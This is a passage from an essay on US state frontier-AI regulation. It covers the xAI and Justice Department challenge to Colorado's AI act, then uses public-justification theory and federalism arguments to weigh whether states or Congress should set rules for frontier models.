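xAI also sued Colorado, in a case that people sometimes cite as evidence that state AI laws cannot survive in court. It did not involve frontier models. Colorado's act of 2024, SB 24-205, concerned discrimination in the use of AI. According to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*, a Reuters report, it covered "high-risk" systems used in decisions about employment, housing, education, health care and finance. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from what the act called algorithmic discrimination, and businesses that used the systems had to assess their effects every year.

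xAI filed its suit on April 9, 2026, before the act took effect. As National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) sets out, the company claimed that the act would force it to change what its chatbot Grok says, in violation of the First Amendment. It also claimed that Colorado was regulating conduct beyond its borders, because the act applied to any system that affected even one Coloradan, and that the burdens failed the *Pike* test. After the pork decision, the claim about borders could not succeed merely by showing effects in other states. The *Pike* claim remained open.

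The Justice Department joined the case later in April. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* had reported in January that the department planned to challenge state AI laws for burdening interstate commerce and conflicting with federal rules. In Colorado, it instead argued that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause. It said the act required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups but allowed some discrimination in favor of diversity. Requiring companies to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor does not raise this issue.

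Accounts differ on what the court did. Jung, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, says that the Justice Department "won its first legal challenge" and that the court "fully blocked enforcement". Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines and cancel a hearing because the legislature might replace the act. It reports that a magistrate judge then protected companies from penalties and investigation for alleged violations up to 14 days after any decision on xAI's request to block the law. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes a promise not to enforce the act against xAI only.

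An order that both sides request does not decide whether a law is constitutional. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled on the suits, and that Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14. As of June 22, Jung still expected Polis to sign it, so his account was out of date on at least that point. The replacement dropped most of the contested duties, and the challengers gained no precedent to use elsewhere.

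Jung himself doubts that lawsuits can stop the states. Each suit targets one law, the challenger must prove that law unconstitutional, and the Justice Department would find it harder to sue without a company like xAI also suing. By the end of November 2026, news outlets had reported no suit against California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17. Large developers must register with the state by January 1, 2027, so a company that wants to challenge the act will soon have a specific requirement it can refuse to meet.

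## When a national rule counts as publicly justified

The moral case for state laws on frontier AI depends partly on whether a national rule could be publicly justified, because one argument for leaving the matter to the states is that none could.

### The presumption of liberty

Public justification rests on the presumption of liberty, the view that "the burden of justification falls on the interferer", as the philosopher Stanley Benn put it. Someone who leaves other people alone owes them no explanation. A developer therefore does not have to prove that it should be free to train a model before doing so, but a government that wants to fine the developer has to give reasons.

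The Public Justification Principle sets the standard for those reasons. Gerald Gaus, who developed the test in great detail, and Kevin Vallier defended it in a 2009 article on religion in politics. On their version, a coercive law is justified only if every member of the public has conclusive reason to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* asks for "sufficient" reason instead, which gives this formula:

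law L is justified for public P ⇔ every member i of P has a sufficient reason Rᵢ to endorse L

A reason is sufficient when some considerations favor it and none defeats it. The small i means that each person can have a different reason. Even if 250 million adults have sufficient reason to endorse a law, the law is not publicly justified if one adult does not.

For Gaus, a publicly justified law creates both a duty to obey and a right to enforce. In a note to *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, Gaus (2010) set out a weaker version, under which everyone need only accept that officials may enforce the law. He doubted this version because a company that resisted such a law might be doing nothing wrong, even though officials would be justified in enforcing it.

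The public in the formula consists of people, even when a law mostly binds corporations. It includes a company's founders, employees and shareholders as citizens, along with everyone else in whose name the government acts.

### Which reasons count

Suppose Congress considers requiring AI firms to publish safety plans. A nurse supports the rule because she fears an engineered virus. A pastor supports it because he thinks people should not build minds they cannot govern, and a retired accountant supports it because he thinks firms should keep the promises they make in public. Convergence theorists, including Gaus and Vallier, count all three reasons, as long as other people can see that each makes sense by its holder's standards. Consensus theorists, the majority in this field, want reasons that everyone could share or at least judge by common standards, so they would probably not count the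 pastor's.

The choice between the two matters even more for opponents of a law. Under convergence, a person's own religious or philosophical convictions can supply a defeater, a reason why the proposed law is worse than no law from that person's reasonable standpoint. Gaus and Vallier accepted this consequence. Convergence therefore allows more reasons to count both for and against a law, but because the law must be justified to everyone, the additional reasons against it usually have the greater effect.

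Theorists in both camps idealize, meaning they ask what a person would have reason to accept if she had better information and reasoned better. They do this because people refuse things out of stubbornness, laziness or confusion, and a law should not fail because someone misread it. Radical idealization gives the person all relevant facts and perfect logic. Moderate idealization, which Gaus chose, corrects only the errors that a decent amount of thought would reveal and doesn't change her values. In a review of Gaus's main book, *The Order of Public Reason*, Matthew Lister (2011) describes its "Members of the Public" as mildly idealized versions of real people, who reason from their own values but try to make rules impartially for everyone.

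### Four people and four options

An invented example shows how the test works. Congress has four options:

- N: no rule for frontier models
- T: developers must publish a safety plan and report incidents
- A: everything in T, plus a yearly independent audit
- L: developers need a license before they train a model

Four people make up the whole public, and each has already thought the matter through.

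| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | L | A | T | N |
| Second | A | T | N | T |
| Third | T | L | A | A |
| Worst | N | N | L | L |

Ana thinks a model that escapes control could kill a great many people, so she wants the strictest rule and would take any rule over none. Ben also wants a rule, but he expects a licensing office to be slow and to protect existing companies. Cleo wants companies to disclose what they do. She thinks compulsory audits would reassure the public without making anyone safer, and she would rather have no rule than one that requires them. Dev expects advanced AI to bring cures and wealth soon, and he thinks any reporting requirement will grow into heavier regulation.

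Gaus's procedure first drops any option that everyone ranks below some other option. It then drops any option that even one person ranks below the default, which here is N. Gaus called the remaining laws the optimal eligible set, or eligible set for short. Everyone has reason to accept any law in this set over having no law, even if they would have preferred another one in the set.

Among Ana, Ben and Cleo, T is the only eligible law, because all three rank it above N and Cleo ranks A and L below N. Once Dev is included, no law is eligible, because he ranks T below N. The country then has no publicly justified rule for frontier models.

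Majority voting gives different results. Among the first three people, A beats each of the other options by two votes to one, so a majority would enact an audit law that Cleo has reason to reject. With Dev included, T, a law that the test rules out, beats N by three votes to one.

Gaus knew that an empty set threatened his theory. He answered that people gain so much from having shared rules that they will usually accept an imperfect one over none. *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?* (Andrew Lister, 2011) reproduces one of Gaus's examples, in which four people rank four proposals differently but all prefer two of them to having no rule. His answer is convincing for property or contracts, where life without any rule would be miserable. It is less convincing for frontier models, because people can go about their lives without a special rule for them, and Dev thinks they would do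 so happily.

The size of the population makes the problem worse. The United States has more than 250 million adults. If only one in a million still held Dev's ranking after careful thought, more than 250 people would hold it, and a rule fails Gaus's test if even one does. Whether any national rule for frontier models can pass therefore depends on whether reasonable people can hold Dev's view at all, and on whether N deserves its privileged place in the comparison.

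### Is having no rule a neutral starting point?

Having no frontier law (N) is less alarming than Ana may think. Gaus noted that "no law" on a subject leaves social practices in place and need not bring chaos. Under N, victims could still sue negligent developers, prosecutors could charge fraud and computer crime, and companies could publish safety plans voluntarily.

Still, N is not free of coercion. *Gaus on Coercion and Welfare-State Capitalism* makes this point against Gaus with an argument from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Suppose one man owns two houses and another is homeless. The state can transfer one house to the homeless man and threaten to punish the owner if he refuses, or it can leave both houses with the owner and threaten to punish the homeless man if he moves in. Both arrangements rely on force, and the second looks like non-interference only because we are used to it.

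A frontier developer relies on the same kind of protection. If Ana cut the power to a data center because she feared the model inside, the police would arrest her. But the parallel is incomplete, because moving the house replaces one threat with another, while a reporting duty would leave trespass law unchanged and add a new threat against the developer. Cohen's argument shows that the state already takes part in frontier AI development under N, but not that N and T are equally coercive.

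The risk that developers impose on others is a more serious difficulty. If Ana is right, a company that trains a dangerous model exposes her to a chance of death that she never agreed to. The presumption of liberty protects people from interference, so it is strange to make her justify herself. Gaus himself accepted that once someone has shown an act to be harmful, the person who does it has to explain why he should remain free to do it (quoted in Ganghof 2012, *Does Public Reason Require Supermajoritarian Democracy?*).

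Applying this view to frontier models means deciding first whether training them harms anyone, and then whether the state should regulate it. Dev disputes that training harms anyone. He could say that a chance of harm is not yet a harm, and that Ana's estimate of the chance is far too high. Drivers also expose strangers to a small chance of death, but they must hold a license and obey speed limits, so the comparison supports Ana at least as much as it supports Dev.

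Ganghof thinks the two-stage approach would encourage dishonesty. He imagines legislators who can see that banks took harmful risks but deny it because they fear that admitting the harm would lead to overly strict regulation. A legislator who privately worried about frontier models could have the same motive to call them harmless, if admitting the risk would make licensing hard to resist.

If the burden did shift, the default would change. Training might then require a license (L) unless everyone had reason to prefer another arrangement. Ben, Cleo and Dev all rank both T and A above L, but Ana ranks L first, so nothing could replace it, and she would have the veto that Dev has when N is the default. Each of the four people has a different favorite, so whichever option is the default, one of them can block all the others. The presumption of liberty makes N the default and so gives Dev the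 veto, which is justified only to the extent that the presumption is justified when one person's liberty puts another person's life at risk.

State laws also change the default, which affects what people have reason to accept from Congress. Dev ranked N first assuming it meant no rule anywhere. But if Congress declines to act, the state laws remain, including the audit requirement in Illinois. Dev prefers T to A, so he might welcome a national version of T that displaced the state laws. Ana and Ben prefer A to T, so they would now have reason to reject it.

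### Would Dev's ranking survive better information?

That depends on why he holds it. Suppose Dev opposes T because he thinks it would force companies to publish their trade secrets. Any rule modeled on the state laws would let companies remove such material, so a moderately idealized Dev would drop the objection and might put T first. If he instead opposes T because he owns shares in a developer, an impartial Dev would have to set those shares aside, because according to Matthew Lister, Gaus did not let people favor a rule only because they expected to be in a privileged position under it.

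Dev's actual reasons are harder to dismiss. He predicts that reporting duties will expand and that patients waiting for new drugs will die because of delay. Informed people disagree about both predictions. New York's act gives him some evidence for the first, since it allows an office to consider further reporting requirements. Correcting errors of fact would not change Dev's ranking here unless he had also weighed the evidence wrongly. His ranking would be even more secure if he thought the state should never compel a peaceful business to explain itself, because moderate idealization does not change his values.

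Radical idealization might settle the dispute. If Dev and Ana were fully informed, they would both know whether frontier models are going to cause a catastrophe, and they might well agree. But nobody can find out what they would agree on. The actual Dev could also ask why he should be bound by the verdict of an all-knowing version of himself who is effectively a stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes a similar doubt to the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff, who thought it patronizing to coerce people on the basis of an idealized version of them. The complaint is fair here because the missing information is exactly what the two sides are arguing about.

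Gaus's own version of the test, which uses moderate idealization and convergence, would exclude some Devs but probably not all of them. To show that a national rule passes, one would have to show that no one could reasonably reject even a duty to publish and report, which is a large claim to make about a technology whose effects nobody can yet predict.

### One law or several

Whether a policy passes the test also depends on whether people judge it separately or as part of a package. Andrew Lister uses the example of property rights and public funding for opera. Judged separately, property rights pass and opera funding fails. If the only choice is both or neither, both pass, because no reasonable person would give up property rights to avoid paying for opera.

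Congress could do the same with frontier models. Suppose federal law did not yet ban hacking, and Congress combined such a ban with L, the license, in one bill. Cleo and Dev both rank L last, but each may think that having no law against hacking would be worse than having a licensing office. If so, all four people consider the combined bill better than nothing. L, the least popular option, has then become eligible because it was combined with an unrelated law that everyone wants.

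Lister's obvious remedy is to separate the policies and hold the popular one fixed. Dev can then reject the license without also rejecting the ban on hacking. But splitting policies can turn into a demand that everyone accept every additional bit of coercion. Suppose Cleo changed her mind and ranked the options T, A, N, L. Leaving Dev aside, everyone would then prefer both T and A to nothing, and on Gaus's view a vote could choose between them. But if the audit has to pass separately, Cleo's preference for T over A is enough to defeat it. Lister warns that the more finely one divides the coercion, the closer the most libertarian of the reasonable citizens comes to being a dictator.

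Gaus rejected this step-by-step version because, in his view, it confuses a law that is better than nothing with the best law. He also pointed out that coercion may bring benefits only above a certain level, so someone can reasonably want a strong law but not a weak one.

Some people cannot judge each issue separately. Imagine a fifth person, Eve, who supports safety plans with audits but thinks that plans without audits would mislead the public and be worse than nothing. She cannot say whether she favors safety plans until she knows whether audits will be required. Gaus held that two issues are independent only if every member of the public can judge one without knowing the outcome of the other. By that standard, Eve's view alone means that plans and audits are not independent issues.

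Lister counted the ways a person's view of one policy can depend on another. Two yes-or-no policies produce four combinations, which a person can rank in 24 ways. Only 8 of these rankings keep the person's view of each policy the same whatever happens to the other. If even one reasonable person holds one of the other 16, the policies have to be tested for public justification together, and larger packages are easier to justify.

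Lister concludes from disputes of this kind that public justification cannot decide which laws people must obey. Reasonable people will disagree about which laws belong together, how coercive each one is and what the default should be, and therefore about which laws are eligible. If each person had to obey only the laws he judged eligible, hardly any law would bind everyone. Lister keeps the principle as an ideal that can guide citizens and legislators. On his view, Dev can complain that T falls short of full justification, but this does not entitle a developer who agrees with Dev to ignore T.

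### Safety as a shared reason

In *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong, who follows John Rawls, tests the reasons for a law instead of the law itself. A law needs a plausible case built from values that citizens share as free and equal, but citizens do not have to agree that it is the best law, or even that it is better than having no law.

Quong distinguishes foundational from justificatory disagreement. In a foundational disagreement, people share no premises that could serve as a common standard, as when one side appeals to scripture and the other rejects it. In a justificatory disagreement, people share the relevant values but rank or apply them differently. Quong holds that only a foundational disagreement makes a law illegitimate.

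Few political values are as widely shared as protection from death and injury. Dev shares it, but he thinks T would do little for safety and would delay medicines that save lives. That is a disagreement about how to apply shared values, so he can no longer veto T. T and A both qualify as publicly justified. L probably does too, because a license also aims at safety. A ban on training that rested only on the pastor's belief about artificial minds would not qualify.

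Rawls wanted citizens to rely on scientific conclusions only when those were uncontroversial, and the size of the catastrophic risk from frontier models is controversial. A strict reading that excluded disputed forecasts would weaken Ana's main argument for L. T would be easier to justify, because uncertainty is itself a reason to ask companies what they know. But the strict reading would also exclude Dev's forecast of cures, and if neither side could discuss the future, there would be very little to say about frontier AI.

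Andrew Lister doubts that Quong can separate disagreements about justice from disagreements about the good life. Quong says that reasonable disagreements about justice are always justificatory, because he counts people as reasonable only if they already accept certain political values. Lister replies that a similar definition would make disagreements about the good life justificatory too. His criticism matters less for safety than for policies such as public support for the arts, because preventing mass death does not depend on a controversial idea of how to live.

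Quong's more lenient standard also settles less, because it would let Congress choose N, T, A or L and gives Dev's defeat no special importance. If it is the right standard, a national rule can be legitimate despite deep disagreement about AI, and states can no longer argue that only they could legitimately pass one. They would need another reason to act, such as Congress not having done so.

### Authority without everyone's agreement

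Some philosophers reject the whole requirement, partly because reasonable people also disagree about the Public Justification Principle. If the principle applies to itself, it seems to fail its own test. If it doesn't, its defenders have to explain the exception. Some defenders reply that their version passes the test, and others that a principle for judging laws need not meet the standard it sets for laws.

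Thomas Christiano bases the authority of law on democratic procedure. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that people have conflicting interests and tend to mistake what suits them for what is just. Giving them an equal say in making the law treats them as equals in a way they can all see. A person who loses a fair vote and then disobeys puts his own judgment above everyone else's. Christiano holds that a majority may not take away the minority's vote or basic liberties, but a duty to publish a safety plan does neither. On his view, T binds Dev if it wins the vote, however good Dev's reasons for opposing it were.

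Ganghof reaches a similar result using Gaus's own theory. In the 1990s, Gaus argued that legislatures should make new laws hard to pass, because a tyrannical law is worse than the absence of a good one. Ganghof answers that such a bias protects existing law, good or bad. If a country had an 80 percent tax rate, a bill to cut it to 20 percent would face the same obstacle as a new tax. Gaus had also written that inequalities of power in lawmaking need conclusive justification. Since people can reasonably dispute the case for a bias against new laws, Ganghof concludes that Gaus should have settled for majority rule.

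Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a directive normally has authority over someone if following it would help them act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgment would. Developers already have reason not to cause a catastrophe, but a company racing its competitors may underestimate the danger of its own model. On this view, T is fairly easy to justify because it leaves the choice of safeguards to the companies. L is much harder to justify because it requires an official to be better than the developer at telling which models are safe to train. If the licensing office could not hire people who understood the models, L would lack authority even if every citizen had voted for it.

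David Enoch gives the opponents of a law even less protection. In *Against Public Reason* (2015), he denies that a reasonable person's refusal to accept a law makes it illegitimate in the way public reason theorists suppose. He judges a law by whether the reasons for it are good. If frontier models are dangerous and T would make them safer without much burden, Congress may enact T and Dev is wrong. If they are not dangerous, T may be a mistake even though most people want it.

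Raz and Enoch avoid Dev's veto, but they bring back the question that Ana and Dev could not settle. A legislature cannot look up the correct answer, so it has to act on somebody's estimate of the risk. Christiano's view is easier to apply because everyone can see who won the vote. But it leaves open which voters should take part, which is a problem when one state's law binds people in other states.

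### Deadlock and lack of justification

The absence of a federal statute on frontier models has at least two possible explanations, and observers can't tell from the absence alone which is correct. There may be no national rule that everyone has reason to accept, or there may be one that Congress has failed to pass.

Before Dev joins, the group is Ana, Ben and Cleo, who all prefer T to N. But suppose Ana and Ben refuse to vote for anything without audits, because they hope to get A next year, while Cleo refuses to vote for anything with audits. If a bill needs all three votes, none passes, and they are left with N, which Ana and Ben rank last and Cleo ranks second. This is deadlock, because the eligible set still contains T. When Dev joins, the eligible set becomes empty, so even a Congress that worked perfectly could not find a rule that passed Gaus's test.

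According to Ganghof, a legislature can err by enacting a law outside the eligible set or by failing to enact one inside it. Congress is especially prone to the second error. A bill has to pass both houses, most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the President can veto a bill that passes. A proposal with 59 supporters in the Senate can fail without anyone having shown that it was unjustified. Ganghof adds that lawmaking takes effort, and that people tend to prefer existing arrangements even when they think a reform would improve matters. Congress's failure to pass a national rule is therefore poor evidence that none could be justified.

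A legislator's position on a bill may also reveal little about her view of a particular rule in it. A member of Congress could oppose the Obernolte–Trahan draft to protect her state's law and still prefer a national duty to publish safety plans to no duty at all.

Opinion polls partly avoid that problem, because pollsters can ask about rules apart from any bill. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Only 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. This result counts against the idea that Congress has held back because voters oppose regulation.

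Support of 80 percent for rules in general does not show that a particular rule is publicly justified, and the missing 20 percent is only part of the reason. Many people can support regulation while every strict version of it has many opponents. In the four-person example, Ana, Ben and Cleo (75 percent) would all say that they want some rule, but only two of them prefer A to no rule, and only two prefer L to no rule.

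A poll also records people's current views, which may rest on poor information. Some of the 9 percent might change their minds if they learned how little T requires, and some of the 80 percent might turn against it if they learned that smaller companies also had to report incidents. Even a unanimous poll would prove little, because a survey of 3,000 people will almost certainly miss an objection that only one person in a million holds. A poll also lacks the authority that Christiano finds in a vote, because the people answering it aren't making law.

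What a state can claim for its own law depends on whether Congress is deadlocked or a national rule lacks justification. If T is eligible nationally and Congress is deadlocked, a state that enacts T fills a gap, and a later federal T could replace the state's law without wronging anyone. If Dev's objection stands, T would impose on him something he has good reason to reject, whether Congress or his own state enacted it. A state could claim to do better than Congress only if dividing the four people between states put Dev in one whose rule, or lack of one, he had reason to accept.

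## How states might settle what the nation cannot

The case for devolution, which means leaving the question to the states, rests on the hope that a rule for frontier models might be acceptable to every Californian even if none is acceptable to every American. People in one state may agree with each other more than the whole country does, those who dislike their state's law can leave, and legislatures that try different rules may find out which ones work. Scholars developed these arguments mostly for local matters such as roads, taxes and gambling, and all three face problems when applied to a product that a few companies sell everywhere.

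### Fewer people, fewer objections

In the four-person example, N stands for no rule, T for published safety plans and incident reports, A for the same duties plus an audit, and L for a license. Dev's objection to T left the whole group with N. If Ana and Ben lived in one state and Cleo and Dev in another, Ana and Ben's state could justify T, A or L over N, because both of them prefer all three to N. They would then drop T, because both prefer A to it, and choose between A (Ben's favorite) and L (Ana's). Dev would still block every rule in the other state.

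This division leaves nobody worse off. Ana and Ben avoid N, which they both rank last, and Cleo and Dev keep the situation they would have had anyway. This assumes that the first state's law has no effect in the second, which is doubtful for AI.

It also matters who lives with whom. Four people can form two pairs in three ways:

| One state | Rules both residents prefer to N | Other state | Rules both residents prefer to N |
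|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | T, A, L | Cleo, Dev | None |
| Ben, Cleo | T | Ana, Dev | None |
| Ana, Cleo | T | Ben, Dev | None |

Whoever shares a state with Dev gets no rule, and in the second arrangement that person is Ana, who fears a catastrophe most. State borders help most when people who agree already live in the same state, but the borders of Illinois were not drawn to group people by their views on AI.

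Real states are also very large. Suppose again that one American adult in a million shares Dev's ranking, and that these people live scattered across the country at random. The probability that a state with n adults contains none of them is:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^n ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

Illinois has roughly 10 million adults, so the chance that it has no Dev is about 1 in 22,000. For California, with roughly 30 million, the chance is about 1 in 10 trillion. A state is more likely than not to have no Dev only if it has fewer than about 700,000 adults, and only a handful of states are that small. A state's smaller population is therefore not enough reason to expect its law to pass Gaus's test. Every Dev would have to live outside the state, which is unlikely in California because many people there build AI for a living.

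### Counting satisfied people

A weaker form of the argument holds if the aim is only to leave fewer people under a law they reject. In *Federalism*, a review of a book on the framers' plans for the states, the law professor McConnell (1987) complained that the book gave no reason to care whether the states kept their powers. *Why States Rather Than a Single Consolidated Nation?* (McConnell, 2024) offers several reasons. One dates from the debate over ratifying the Constitution, when a pamphleteer called the Impartial Examiner wrote that among societies with such different interests "no uniform rule for the whole seems to be practicable".

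McConnell illustrates the point with two states of 100 people each. In State A, 70 people want to ban sports betting. In State B, 40 do. A national vote bans betting everywhere, which pleases 110 people and displeases 90. If the states vote separately, A bans betting and B allows it. That pleases 70 people in A and 60 in B, or 130 in total.

The 20 extra people come from State B, where the majority now gets its way. For two states of equal size, separate votes please more people only if the two majorities want opposite things. The gain is then twice the more closely divided state's distance from an even split. State A is 20 people away from 50 and State B is 10 away, so the gain is 2 × 10 = 20. If both states split 55 to 45 in favor of a ban, separate votes gain nothing, because 110 people get what they want either way. There is also no gain if one state has 70 supporters and the other has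 51, because both would pass the same law even though opinion differs a good deal between them.

A head count doesn't measure how strongly people feel. It doesn't measure public justification either, since a person can lose a vote and still have sufficient reason to accept the result. But by this measure devolution has a modest advantage, even if every state has dissenters. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Unity Through Diversity* (2024) that variation between states also reduces political conflict, even if people rarely or never move, because more of them live under policies they like and they have less reason to fear the federal government.

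Congress can write laws that vary by place, but the comparison with a national vote assumes that it must impose one rule on everybody. Hills (2009), in *Federalism and Public Choice*, points out that economists who write about federalism often make this assumption without explaining it. Congress could, for example, require safety plans nationwide and let each state decide whether a company that sells there must also hire an auditor. A defender of devolution has to explain why Congress would fail to do that. The explanation may be that Congress has trouble passing any AI law, but then the argument depends on deadlock rather than on differences between the states.

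### Does opinion about AI follow state borders?

There is little published evidence on this. National polls don't help much, because a survey that samples 3,000 adults in proportion to population will include about 120 people from Illinois and five from Wyoming. On an evenly split question, the Illinois figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the Wyoming sample would be too small to produce a usable figure.

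On the general question of whether to have AI safety rules, separate state votes would probably please no more people than a national vote. In the Gallup survey, 80 percent of adults put safety rules ahead of speed, and 9 percent preferred the reverse. For the two groups to be equal in a state, its margin would have to be 71 points smaller than the national one, which is a very large difference.

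Opposing majorities are more plausible on how strict the rules should be. Illinois might want audits and Texas might not, even if most people in both want companies to publish safety plans. The gain from letting states decide would then come from the difference between a transparency rule and an audit rule, and would be smaller than people may imagine if they picture a country divided between believers and skeptics.

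State legislation is a rough substitute for polls. All three states with frontier laws have Democratic governors and legislatures, which suggests that opinion might follow party lines and so, to some extent, state borders. Utah is a partial counterexample. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December discussion in Washington at which Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, described his bill. It would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and would protect employees who disclose problems, which is close to what California requires. Fiefia said that public support for mandatory audits also seemed strong. But he withdrew the bill earlier in 2026 and plans to bring it back, and a sponsor's impression of public support is weak evidence. If he is right, a conservative state and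 a liberal one want much the same law, and McConnell's arithmetic is no reason for them to vote separately.

### Leaving

Philosophers of public reason usually expect citizens to arrive at justified laws by arguing with each other. In *Exit, Voice, and Public Reason*, Vallier (2018) adds that citizens who think a law cannot be publicly justified can also leave. Their departure puts pressure on the state to change the law, and Vallier thinks this pressure is sometimes more effective than deliberation. Federalism lets citizens leave a state without leaving the country. The terms in the title come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who distinguished between leaving an organization (exit) and trying to change it from inside (voice).

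Suppose Illinois required a license before training (L), and many people who think like Cleo and Dev moved to Indiana. Illinois would lose their taxes and their work, and legislators who had ignored their letters might now listen. The legislature could return to a milder rule, which is the effect Vallier describes. It could also keep L, which would face fewer objections with the objectors gone. In McConnell's example, such sorting could in principle put all 200 people under the rule they prefer, if the 30 in State A who oppose the betting ban changed places with the 40 in State B who want it.

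The economist Charles Tiebout gave the idea its classic form in 1956. He imagined many communities offering different combinations of services and taxes, so that people revealed what they wanted by choosing where to live. Hills sets out the many conditions required for this to work perfectly. Moving must cost nothing, people must know what every community offers, and there must be many communities to choose from, each able to attract or turn away newcomers until it reaches its ideal size. The good and bad effects of each policy must also stay within the community that adopts it.

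Somin (2014), in *Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom*, argues that people have more reason to become informed when they choose where to live than when they vote. An American has roughly a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and so has little reason to study the candidates closely, whereas someone choosing where to live usually decides the outcome. In the early twentieth century, millions of poor Black southerners learned that conditions were better in the North and moved there, even though most had little schooling and southern governments often tried to keep them ignorant. Somin accepts that moving costs, competition to weaken regulation and the oppression of local minorities can limit foot voting, but he thinks critics exaggerate all three.

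Those migrants escaped the segregation laws of Mississippi or Alabama because the laws applied only within each state. It is much less clear what someone would escape by moving away from a frontier AI law. If Dev is an ordinary chatbot user in Illinois, the state's act gives him no duties, but it may raise the price he pays, because the developer has to hire an auditor, and it may delay a new model. If he moves to Indiana, he will probably find the same chatbot at the same price, with the same release date. Any price increase would be tiny anyway. If a law cost developers $50 million a year and they passed all of it on to 250 million American adults, each would pay 20 cents a year.

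Ana gains just as little by moving in the opposite direction. If she leaves Indiana for Illinois to get audited models, she will find the same ones people already use in Indiana. If the audit made a model less likely to escape its developer's control, people in both states benefit equally.

Dev may even be worse off after he moves to Indiana. Illinois no longer acts in his name, which might matter to him if he objects to belonging to a public that coerces peaceful businesses. But if his complaint is that audits delay cures, moving doesn't resolve it, and he can no longer vote against the legislators responsible.

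Some rules depend on where a person is. An engineer thinking of reporting a danger may be better off working in California, where SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation, than in New York, whose act has no whistleblower section. If a state forbade companies to offer large models to its residents, people could regain access by crossing the border. Leaving therefore protects ordinary users against a harsh ban but does almost nothing for them under T or A. This is a smaller defect than it sounds, since T and A require so little of ordinary residents that hardly anyone would move because of them. But it does mean that a state has not shown that its law is justified just because its residents stay. They may stay because they accept the law, have never heard of it, or would not be helped by leaving.

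### Smaller units and departing companies

People could move more easily between smaller units. Somin wants to extend foot voting "all the way down" to local governments and private communities, and the arithmetic about dissenters also favors small units, since a town is more likely than Illinois to contain no one who thinks like Dev. But Hills describes a dilemma that he calls fiscal equivalence, borrowing a term from the economist Mancur Olson. Smaller jurisdictions give people more choice, but each is more likely to adopt policies whose effects fall on outsiders. A middle size may work tolerably well for roads or schools, but even California is too small to contain the effects of frontier models. A unit that could contain most of them would have to be at least as large as the United States, and people could leave it only by emigrating.

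The laws most directly affect the people who own and run the developers. A company's departure would get a governor's attention sooner than Dev's would. To escape the laws in New York or Illinois, a company would have to stop offering its models there as well as move its head office, because both states require registration even from a company that only deploys its models there. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, warned at the December discussion that services might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult. He was thinking particularly of smaller businesses, which frontier laws mostly don't cover.

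Pressure from companies also does not reliably push a state toward a justified law. Suppose everyone in a state has reason to accept T, but the largest developer threatens to withdraw unless the legislature repeals it. The state might give in and abandon a law that nobody could reasonably reject. The general fear is that states will compete for business by weakening regulation, which lawyers call a race to the bottom. Hills reports that by the late 1990s legal scholars agreed that the theory had not held up well in its general form. Richard Revesz had argued in 1992 that a state will balance jobs against pollution correctly if all the costs and benefits fall on its own residents. That condition is not met for frontier models, because most of the people whom a dangerous model could hurt live outside any one state.

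Competition among states can also make rules too strict, as in McConnell's example of product liability. A state can adopt generous rules that help its own injured residents while manufacturers elsewhere pay, but it can do little to protect its own manufacturers from lawsuits in other states. The effect of competition on frontier AI rules may depend on whether legislators are thinking about companies they hope to attract or companies they only expect to regulate.

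Hills adds that exit is of little use unless some other state is better governed, and that good government depends on voice. Somin counts 49 alternatives to one's own state, but they offer few choices to someone who wants a frontier law. As of December 2026, 47 states have no such law, and the other three have very similar ones.

### Fifty laboratories

The slogan for the argument about learning comes from Louis Brandeis's 1932 Supreme Court dissent, which defended an Oklahoma law restricting who could sell ice. Brandeis wrote that a state may "serve as a laboratory" for social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". McConnell quotes the passage with approval but considers the ice law itself a particularly stupid favor to a special interest. At the December discussion, Fiefia similarly called the states "laboratories of democracy" that could give Congress examples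 to build on.

Müller (2019) makes a more ambitious philosophical argument in *Political Pluralism, Disagreement and Justice*. He defends what he calls polycentric democracy, a system of political units with differing degrees of independence. He regards reasonable disagreement as a resource, because people with different perspectives can put different ideas into practice, and thinks theorists have been wrong to treat it as a nuisance or a threat. He concludes that only institutions that benefit from diversity in this way can be expected to produce an overlapping consensus, meaning agreement that people reach from different starting points.

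For frontier models, Ana's state would adopt L and Dev's would keep N, so the two could stop arguing for a while. If Ana's state then has safer models and just as many new medicines, Dev would have a reason to change his ranking. He might come to have reason to accept a national rule that he can reasonably reject today. In that case, devolution would be a step toward a justified national law instead of a permanent substitute for it.

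So far, however, the states have copied more than they have experimented. New York's amendment replaced much of the state's own design with California's text, and the two states' laws now differ mostly in deadlines, registration, penalties and whistleblower protection.

Illinois's act follows California's in its definitions, safety plan and ban on retaliation, and resembles New York's in its reporting deadline, penalties and registration requirement. Its one large addition is a yearly audit.

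The timing shows that results played almost no part in this. SB 53 had been in force for 85 days when New York's governor signed the amendment, and for about six months when Illinois's governor signed SB 315. Incident reports are not public, and California's first review of the law's definitions was still months away. Legislators had learned what a legislature can pass by reading each other's bills and seeing which ones survived, but nobody yet had evidence on whether the rules made models safer.

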